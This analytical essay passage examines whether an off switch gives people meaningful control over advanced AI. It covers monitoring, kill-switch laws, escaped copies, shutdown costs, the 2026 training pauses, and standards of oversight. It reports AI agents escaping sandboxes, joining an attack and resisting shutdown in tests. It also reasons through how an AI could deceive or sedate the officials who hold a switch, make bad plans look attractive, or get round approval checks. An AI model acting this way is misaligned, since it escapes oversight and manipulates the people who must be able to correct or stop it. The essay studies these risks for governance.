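More monitoring would help, but it would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous. Suppose also that a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. It will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, and only about ten of them will be real.

A company can stop every task that its monitor flags, because stopping one task disrupts very little. It can't shut down its whole service each time, or it would have no service. So a company may respond well to small problems and still hesitate over a large one, because it needs more evidence when it would have to stop more of the system.

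Nobody has settled how much evidence would justify a larger shutdown. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such a threshold, officials would have to argue about how much evidence was enough while the system was still running.

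Anyone trying to switch off a running system would also need to know whose it was. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* crisis exercises, participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to work out who was behind the attack. In July, OpenAI took days to identify its own agents, even though it had access to their records. A government without such access might wrongly blame and threaten a foreign country while the agents carried on.

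### Agreeing to act

A company can stop its own system without asking anyone, but it is less clear who could force it to. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that lawmakers want AI kill switches but it is still unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping a machine halfway through a task can be dangerous. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

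The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for, such as choosing between job applicants. Article 14 will therefore help an employer stop its own hiring software, but it won't give anyone the power to stop a model everywhere it runs.

California's legislature passed a broader requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after the hacking incidents, he ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch among other measures, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

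In the United States Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives further details:

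- The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.
- Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
- A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

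The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill as written might not have covered it. The 15-day reporting deadline is also slow for an emergency, because a system working at 50 times human speed would do about two years of work in that time.

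Whether the penalty would deter a company depends on how much the system earns. A system that brings in $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so a penalty of $20 million a day would be ruinous. One that brought in $20 billion a year would earn about $55 million a day, and its owner might prefer to pay the penalty and keep it running. Officials could presumably still go to court or cut off the company's electricity, but both would take time.

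The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026. In September the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

An American law would not stop a system in another country. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, described a broader off switch to Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. It would be the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict the development, deployment and spread of the most powerful general systems. This would include international agreements to stop advancing the frontier of AI, and ways to verify and enforce them. He conceded that the political will doesn't exist now, and argued for building the ability first so that governments would have the option if they ever wanted it.

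Bourgon's order of priorities makes sense because governments need years to negotiate an agreement and train inspectors, and an emergency might leave them only days. But governments that had the means to stop a system could still fail to act if they had never agreed on a threshold for using it.

The campaign group ControlAI suggests in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments and companies practise by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It gives the example of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which carries regular test messages so that both sides know it works.

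A five-minute shutdown drill would show whether the order reached the right people and whether their controls worked. It would be too short to show whether hospitals and banks could cope with a week-long shutdown. It would also miss any copies of the system that the companies didn't control.

### Reaching every copy

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI in a single building could be "trivially easy". Someone could cut the power or block its internet access. But a widely used AI service runs in many data centres at once, and engineers design it to keep running if any one of them fails, with software automatically sending that centre's work elsewhere. The company can still use its own software to stop the model everywhere, provided its staff control that software.

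The operator also has to decide which copies to stop. METR's investigation of the July attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Stopping only those 700 would have required OpenAI to tell them apart from the rest. Stopping everything is quicker and safer, but it also interrupts harmless work.

An agent also includes the program that calls its model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, compares the model to an actor and the program to the stage and script. If one company cuts off its model, the program can switch to another company's model and continue. The program may be only 20 to 30 lines long and can run on any computer connected to the internet, so Nguyen argues that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the agent.

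Nguyen is right that cutting off a single model may not be enough, but the rest of his argument goes too far. The program can't do much without a capable model, and a few companies run most of the best ones. If they all recognised the agent and refused to serve it, it would have to rely on a model that someone had downloaded or stolen. The choice of model also matters more than his comparison suggests. In the shutdown tests, different models behaved very differently when given the same unfinished job, so switching models might make an agent more or less likely to stop when told to.

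Copies of a model outside the developer's control are the hardest to switch off. In Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener retells, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the words to stop it. He breaks it in two, and each half goes on fetching water. An escaped model could multiply much faster. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 512 in nine days. Each copy would need suitable chips, which would slow the spread, and somebody might notice the missing computing power.

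Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Most of those systems are far too weak to need an emergency stop, however, so people would not have to find them all. There would be fewer places to search if governments tracked the specialised chips that the most capable models need and companies protected their model files from theft.

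Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do if this failed. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looks at three measures that the country might be able to take quickly and alone:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Buildings would shield many computers, and nobody could know the effect without trying it. By his rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might take them for an attack and respond in kind.
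- Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate. It would also disrupt essential services, and it probably wouldn't work completely, because the internet has so many alternative routes.
- Specialised AI programs could hunt down the rogue system. Nobody knows whether they would succeed, and they might get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that countries should concentrate on planning together and preventing such a situation. His assessment shows that people have no dependable last resort if they act too late, and that the available options could do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect. It doesn't show that people could never stop an escaped system, because he deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and any attempt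 to deter or persuade the AI.

### Bearing the cost

People may be unwilling to stop a system even when they know exactly where it is running. According to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom said in a TED talk that switching off a dangerous machine may not be easy if people depend on it, and asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" Nobody designed the internet to resist shutdown, but so much now relies on it that hardly anyone would consider turning it off.

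A simple calculation shows what dependence does to the decision. Suppose that stopping a system costs C for certain, and that letting it run carries a probability p of a disaster that costs H. If stopping would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm (H = 100). When few people use the system, stopping it might do 1 unit of harm, so it is worth stopping if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Once hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it, stopping it might do 40 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 40%. The system may be just as dangerous as before, but people now need much stronger evidence to justify stopping it, and they may come to depend on it even more while they gather that evidence.

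The threshold rises further if stopping might not work. When people can't be sure of reaching every copy, they have to divide C/H by the probability that stopping prevents the disaster:

| Cost of stopping, if the disaster costs 100 | Threshold if stopping always prevents the disaster | Threshold if stopping prevents it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 40% | 80% |
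| 60 | 60% | Stopping is never worthwhile |

This treats stopping as all or nothing, although people can often stop a system for an hour, or for one kind of task, while they investigate. A short stop causes smaller losses, so it needs less evidence. If the possible disaster is human extinction, H is so large that a shutdown would be worthwhile even if it caused large losses and the disaster was very unlikely. But the people deciding would be comparing a loss they could foresee with a disaster that many of them didn't believe in.

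Those who decide whether to switch off a system may also bear only part of the harm from leaving it on. Suppose stopping would cost a company 2, and a disaster would cost the world 100 but the company only 5. Everyone else would want the company to stop once the risk passed 2%, but stopping would make financial sense for the company only if the risk was above 40%. This is a good reason to let a government order a shutdown, though it is less persuasive if the government also runs its services on the system or depends on taxes from the company.

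Some people's livelihoods would depend on the system, and others might regard it as a friend. They could campaign, vote or go to court to keep it running, and if enough of them did, the system wouldn't have to defend itself.

Businesses are already worried about losing access to a model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could disrupt companies' work overnight and cause economic harm if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, said small companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models, while large ones can afford a wider range.

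Barlet and Guccione work for companies that sell security, but their concern is reasonable, and people can prepare for it. A hospital could keep enough staff who know how to work without AI, or pay for a second system as a backup. The backup would make it less disruptive to stop one faulty model, but it wouldn't help if people needed to stop all advanced AI at once. It might even make that harder, because the hospital would feel secure enough to give up working by hand. Keeping trained staff adds to costs every year, and a competitor that didn't do so would have lower costs until its AI had to be switched off.

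### The pauses of 2026

Companies can still choose to stop some of their most advanced work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Part of that training stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

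OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which implies that it began on 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI responded much faster than in July, but its task was easier because it was already watching the model's training run.

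During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training, and also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. The pause gave OpenAI time to find weaknesses it had missed during training, but the company relied on AI agents to find them, so work on making AI easier to stop now depends partly on AI.

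These pauses are evidence against the claim that nobody can stop AI development. OpenAI's second pause covered internal use of its most capable models as well as training. But the pauses were close to the easiest case, because each company was stopping systems on computers it controlled, needed nobody else's agreement, and doesn't seem to have deprived its customers of a service they relied on. Stopping a system against its owner's wishes, when millions of people use it every day, would be much harder, and no government has yet tried it.

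## Whether a working switch amounts to meaningful control

Even a perfect off switch would not guarantee meaningful control over a superintelligence. Suppose one switch could stop all its copies at once, nothing could disable the switch, and the system never resisted. The people holding the switch could certainly stop the superintelligence. But to have meaningful control, they must be able to use the switch in practice, which requires understanding enough to choose well and being able to bear the consequences.

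A passenger who pulls the emergency brake can stop a train but can't make it go to another city. If the driver needed her consent before each stage of the journey, she would also have a veto, the power to refuse a plan before anyone carries it out. To steer, she would have to choose the destination and get the train to take her there. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, it requires steering.

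People with a veto can steer an AI if they can keep refusing plans until they hear one they like, but this depends on who draws up the plans. Suppose three plans would be worth 1, 50 and 100 to people, and switching the AI off would be worth 0. If the AI prefers the first plan and proposes only that one, people who don't know about the others will accept it, because 1 is better than 0. If they knew, they could hold out for a better one. A veto therefore protects people from plans they can see are worse than switching the AI off, but it doesn't ensure that they get a good one.

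### Hens that can switch people off

Imagine a red disc in every battery cage. When a hen pecks it, every human falls unconscious until a hen pecks a disc again. Nobody can break or remove the discs. The hens know what the discs do and peck them only on purpose. These hens could stop anything people do.

Hens with the power to stop people would still have little idea what to stop. A hen sees only what happens in her shed. She would probably stop a vet from vaccinating her, because the needle would frighten her. But managers might meet fifty miles away and decide to put a seventh hen in each cage, or to buy a breed that lays more eggs and breaks more bones. She could stop that meeting just as easily, but she wouldn't know it was happening and couldn't follow it if she did.

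Stopping people would also stop the work they do for her, since unconscious people can't deliver feed or repair fans. She could safely stop people for a few minutes, but that would achieve little unless they knew why she had done it.

When people woke up, they wouldn't know whether she wanted a nest, disliked the noise or objected to the vet, because she couldn't tell them. She couldn't offer to leave the disc alone in return for more space, or ask for anything she had never imagined, such as a cure for a disease.

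But people who had fallen unconscious a few times would pay close attention to hens. They would notice which changes led to fewer pecks, and hens would probably soon have nests, litter and far more room than decades of campaigning have won them. The hens wouldn't have to understand or say anything. The best argument that a switch would be enough is that anyone who fears it has a reason to please whoever holds it, even if the holder knows very little.

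However, people would mainly want to avoid being stopped, and a sedated hen leaves the disc alone just as a contented one does. If it cost £5 a year to keep a hen contented and 10p to keep her sedated, people who cared only about staying conscious would buy the sedative, or breed hens that were afraid of red. Even people who loved hens would want to keep them away from the discs, because every peck would crash cars and kill patients during surgery.

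A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish might treat its off switch in the same way. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark (2026) argues that a goal of protecting human welfare rules out destroying humanity but not managing the few people who can press the switch. Suppose that 1,000 officials hold it on behalf of eight billion people. If the AI deceived or drugged those officials so badly that their lives lost all value, total human welfare would fall by one part in eight million. The AI would have reason to do this if keeping the switch idle advanced its goal by more than that. If keeping the switch idle advanced its goal by 1%, at least 80 million people would have to hold the switch to remove the AI's incentive to do this to all of them.

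The calculation assumes that the AI simply adds up everyone's welfare, that only the officials suffer, and that the AI sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark accepts that the last assumption matters most. Like the unsure robot in the off-switch game, an AI that thinks it may have the wrong goal, or may make mistakes in pursuing it, has a reason to keep its overseers alert. If an AI considers its goal settled, a perfectly working switch that nobody ever presses would be ideal for it.

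### How much a veto is worth

People can do much that hens can't. They can read a plan, ask questions about it and state their terms. How much this helps depends on how well they judge what they read. Suppose a superintelligence proposes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are acceptable, and people are equally likely to be right about an acceptable plan and an unacceptable one:

| How often people judge correctly | Acceptable plans approved | Unacceptable plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is acceptable |
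|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | About 92% |

If *a* is the probability of judging a plan correctly, the last column is:

0.1 × a / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × (1 − a))

If nine in ten of a machine's plans are bad, people who judge them correctly half the time are only guessing. Their veto reduces the harm by halving the number of plans that go ahead, but those plans are no better than if they had approved everything. People who are right 90% of the time approve as many bad plans as good ones. If a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, they would do just as well to leave the machine off. If a bad plan does ten times as much harm, even people who are right 99% of the time get very little from the machine, because 99 units of good come with 90 units of harm.

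A superintelligence that wanted approval could present bad plans so attractively that people would judge plans less accurately than if they guessed. If 100 of 1,000 plans were acceptable and people judged correctly only 30% of the time, they would approve 30 acceptable plans and 630 unacceptable ones. Fewer than 5% of the approved plans would be acceptable, compared with about 10% if people decided by tossing a coin.

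More reviewers would help if they made different mistakes. Suppose three people each judge correctly 90% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and must all agree before a plan goes ahead. Given 100 acceptable plans and 900 unacceptable ones, they will approve about 73 of the acceptable plans and about one of the unacceptable ones. However, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that more review can compensate for reviewers' mistakes, but not for their lack of understanding. If nobody can understand a plan, asking three people instead of one adds little.

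The result also depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. If 900 of the 1,000 plans were acceptable, 90% of the plans people approved by guessing would be acceptable too, but because of the AI's proposals rather than people's judgment. People could insist on understanding every plan before approving it. That would be much safer, but they would have to reject any plan too advanced for them, and such plans are a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligence.

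### Standards for meaningful control

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, proposes a stricter standard. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, lists five things that people need for meaningful control, and a perfect switch fully provides only one of them:

| Requirement | What people must be able to do | What a perfect switch contributes |
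|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what the system is doing | Time to study it while it is off |
| Goal modification | Change what it is trying to achieve | A chance to retrain it while it is off, if they know how |
| Behavioural boundaries | Keep it within set limits | A way to stop it after it crosses a limit, if they notice |
| Decision override | Reverse a particular decision | A way to halt the decision, but only by halting everything else too |
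| Emergency shutdown | Stop it | Everything required |

Corrigibility also takes more than shutdown, which is only the first of the five conditions that Nayebi (2026) lists.

Aguirre argues that people could not meet this standard with a superintelligence even if it shared their aims, because it would think too fast and too deeply for them. He compares them to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. Her staff do 50 hours of work in the hour she spends reading a report, and almost a year's work while she takes a week's holiday.

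A perfect switch would solve the problem of speed, because she could stop the company whenever she needed to think. Her competitors might overtake her during the pause, but she would miss nothing at her own firm. The switch would help much less with the problem of depth. In his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre imagines a newly created AI that is loyal to its owner, a potted fern, and can ask the fern one question a week. The fern could stop the AI for a century and still be unable to form an opinion about what the AI was doing.

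*What Success Might Look Like* describes a similar situation as something to hope for. Alice runs a company that maintains a superintelligence, but she can't understand the details of its work. A copy of the superintelligence looks after her, carries out her plans, and tells her how the research is going when she asks. Alice may live very well, but if that copy is her main source of information, she can't use a switch wisely unless it tells her the truth.

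One response is to demand mathematical proof. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that a guarantee should give the chance of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as in other safety-critical fields. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes that AI will help them prove, for example, that a human can shut down a much more complex system. Such a proof would be extremely valuable, but it would establish only that the switch works, whereas Aguirre also wants people to make the important decisions themselves.

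Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which explains what else a switch needs. Control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight sets policy, or looks for failures so that people can correct them and avoid repeating them. For example, software that watches a system for unusual behaviour and alerts an engineer provides oversight. The engineer exercises control when she stops the system. She needs the switch to act on the alert and, as Wiener pointed out, the switch is of little use to her without that warning.

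People don't always have to watch a system to control it. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can build in limits beforehand because they know how the pump works and what it might have to do. They have neither kind of knowledge about a general-purpose AI in unfamiliar circumstances. Requiring a person to approve each decision may not help either. Manheim and Homewood warn that such people are sometimes there only to satisfy a formal requirement.

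Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer the most exact standard, which they call "shutdown instructability". They use the example of a chatbot designed to keep its user talking for as long as possible. It meets the standard if three conditions hold:

- It is obedient: when the user tells it to stop, it stops, rather than opening a new window and carrying on.
- It ensures that the user is vigilant, meaning that she tells it to stop whenever the information she has makes stopping the better choice on average.
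- It is cautious: stopping it would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of welfare, which counts as 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that, under these conditions, the user does at least as well on average as the neutral level of 0. When stopping would be better than carrying on, she tells the AI to stop and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as stopping, which is worth at least 0.

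A perfect switch ensures obedience but not the other two conditions, a vigilant user and a cautious system. If the user isn't vigilant, perhaps because the system has misled her, she may never use the switch. If the system isn't cautious, she may be right to leave it running and still be badly off. Suppose leaving a hospital's AI on is worth −5 because it is doing harm, but turning it off is worth −50 because nobody remembers how to run the hospital. A vigilant manager would leave it on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem.

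The hens fail in the same way. A hen that kept everyone unconscious all the time would be perfectly vigilant by this definition, but she would starve.

Carey and Everitt also ask what happens if people change their minds. An AI that knows what its user wants might produce good results while ignoring her instructions, but it will be in her way if she later decides that she simply wants it to obey her. They prove that an obedient AI would adapt to such changes as long as its user stays vigilant. This is an advantage of having a switch over relying only on an AI's good aims, because the AI's idea of what people want may not change when their wishes do.

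But even an AI that meets all three conditions could manipulate people about matters other than shutdown. Carey and Everitt describe one that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. She would be right to leave it running, because the cure does her more good than the manipulation does harm. The proof therefore guarantees that she benefits without guaranteeing that she controls what the AI does.

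The guarantee is also hard to obtain. It requires the user to be vigilant every time. Developers who tried to build the conditions in directly would need an exact account of what is good for people, and if they had one, they could simply make an AI that pursued it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user, or training that favours actions with small or reversible effects.

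### Governing experts by dismissing them

A defender of the switch could reply that these standards are too high, because people already govern experts whom they can't fully understand. An airline's directors may be unable to fly a plane or design an engine, and few voters could run a central bank. Directors and voters govern largely through the power to dismiss, which works even when they don't use it, because a chief executive who wants to keep her job tries to please the board. Many companies do well even though, according to research that Manheim and Homewood cite, boards can't control, monitor and oversee a company all at once.

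The journalist Timothy B. Lee extends this argument to AI in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He says organisations have long hired people who might pursue their own interests, and can use many of the same methods to control AI agents. For an important decision, someone typically writes a proposal, and the people responsible review it before anyone carries it out. AI agents could write much better proposals, but managers would still expect to understand them before signing.

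Lee doesn't think managers need to approve every action. When he tried a coding agent that asked for permission before running commands, he often didn't understand the requests. He soon got annoyed and gave it blanket permission for many of them, which is the box-ticking that Manheim and Homewood warn about. He had more success restricting what the agent could access. A company can give each copy of an agent only the files it needs for one task, which would be impractical with an employee who does many different jobs in a week.

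Critics argue that competition will force companies to drop human review because it is slow. Lee replies that carrying out a plan usually takes much longer than reviewing it. An AI might design a factory in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build. If construction takes two years, a month of review makes the project only about 4% longer, and the managers may well catch an expensive mistake.

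*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds that compulsory approvals slow a superintelligence more than they slow people. Suppose a task takes people 100 days of work and 10 days of waiting for permission. An AI that works 100 times as fast needs one day of work and the same 10 days of waiting, so it finishes only 10 times as fast. Even if the AI persuaded someone to give it control of a power grid, it would still have to get past the other checks on who may operate the grid. But these checks fail if the AI can get round them and act before anyone responds, which is most likely in computer systems, where it can act quickly.

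Lee also thinks that even a very intelligent AI would have to consult people, because they know things it doesn't. For example, a chief executive may see a design and realise that she forgot to mention something important, or a customer may want chocolate ice cream although the menu lists vanilla. This is a good reason for an AI to ask people what they want, but not to let them decide, because once it has learned what they want, it has no further need to obey them.

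In the discussion at Understanding AI, one reader objected that restricting an agent works only if it can't hack its way out, and that requiring approval works only if it can't persuade people to approve. OpenAI's agents got out of their restricted environments in 2026, which supported the first point. Another reader pointed out that nobody wants a bodyguard who waits for permission. Lee agreed that combat was one of the harder cases. He expects armies to let drones decide when to fire but leave strategy to generals.

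A third reader predicted that workers would defer to an AI that everyone called superhuman, much as some lawyers have already filed court documents containing an AI's mistakes. Lee replied that those lawyers got into trouble and the profession learned to check. He is probably right about mistakes of this kind, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists, and people can learn by trial and error when they notice their errors and survive them.

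Lee's case is good for present agents, and perhaps for systems somewhat more capable than people. He offers much less evidence about a superintelligence, because he says he doesn't really believe in one.

### Where the comparison with boards and voters fails

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that people can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks and courts because they can monitor the experts, assess their performance and take the power back. A perfect off switch secures only the ability to take the power back. Boards and voters can monitor and assess the people they appoint because they can consult rival experts, share many interests with them, and can interpret the results.

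Directors who doubt their chief executive can ask an auditor, and voters can listen to the opposition. These critics are roughly as capable as the people they criticise, and some of them want the job. With a superintelligence, the only critics of similar ability would be other AI systems. Disagreement between them could be very useful, because one system might expose a flaw in another's plan that people could then check. But if the systems had all learned from similar data and training, they might share the same flaw, and any replacement would be very similar to the system it replaced.

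Much of the good behaviour that people attribute to the threat of dismissal comes from shared interests. A finance minister who isn't standing for re-election is still likely to avoid ruining the economy, because she pays taxes, uses the same currency as the voters and may have children at school in the same country. A chief executive wants to earn a salary, keep a good reputation and stay out of prison. An AI might want none of these things. It would still want to avoid dismissal if that interfered with its goal, but this alone would give it as much reason to deceive the board as to serve it.

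Voters also need to be able to understand the results in time to act on them. They can notice that prices have doubled without understanding a central bank's models. Because voters have some control over institutions whose workings they can't follow, the claim in a Gresham College (2026) lecture that people can't control or govern a system they can't read is too strong. Voters could judge an AI that promised cheaper electricity next year, but they would find it much harder to judge one that was reshaping their children's education, or one whose plan would do its harm in thirty years.

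An AI could also make bad results look good. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while skillfully hiding his drug use. The sport's authorities had the power to ban him throughout but lacked the evidence that would have led them to use it.

Human institutions partly make up for such failures by having several checks. Suppose that auditors, regulators, journalists and courts each have a 50% chance of catching a fraud. If they work independently, a fraud has about a 6% chance of escaping all four. Rost argues that checks like these would begin to fail together against a superintelligence, because they all depend on people understanding what it is doing. If none of the four understood the fraud, its chance of escape would be close to 100%. He adds that the AI might understand its supervisors far better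 than they understood it, which would reverse the usual relationship.

The parallel with boards and voters therefore weakens as the gap in ability grows. It holds reasonably well when an AI is better than people at engineering but they can test its bridges, but poorly when an AI advises a government on everything, chooses which facts ministers see and has no human rival.

A working switch would still help people avoid what Cold Takes calls the King Lear problem, which is that an AI that behaves well while people have power over it may not continue to do so once it has power over them. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him, and learns how they will treat him only when he can't take it back. People who kept a working switch would not have to give up power in this way, and the AI would have to behave as though they could stop it for as long as it believed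 they might. But if they came to depend on it so heavily that no evidence could persuade them to switch it off, it would have as much power over them as Lear's daughters had over him.
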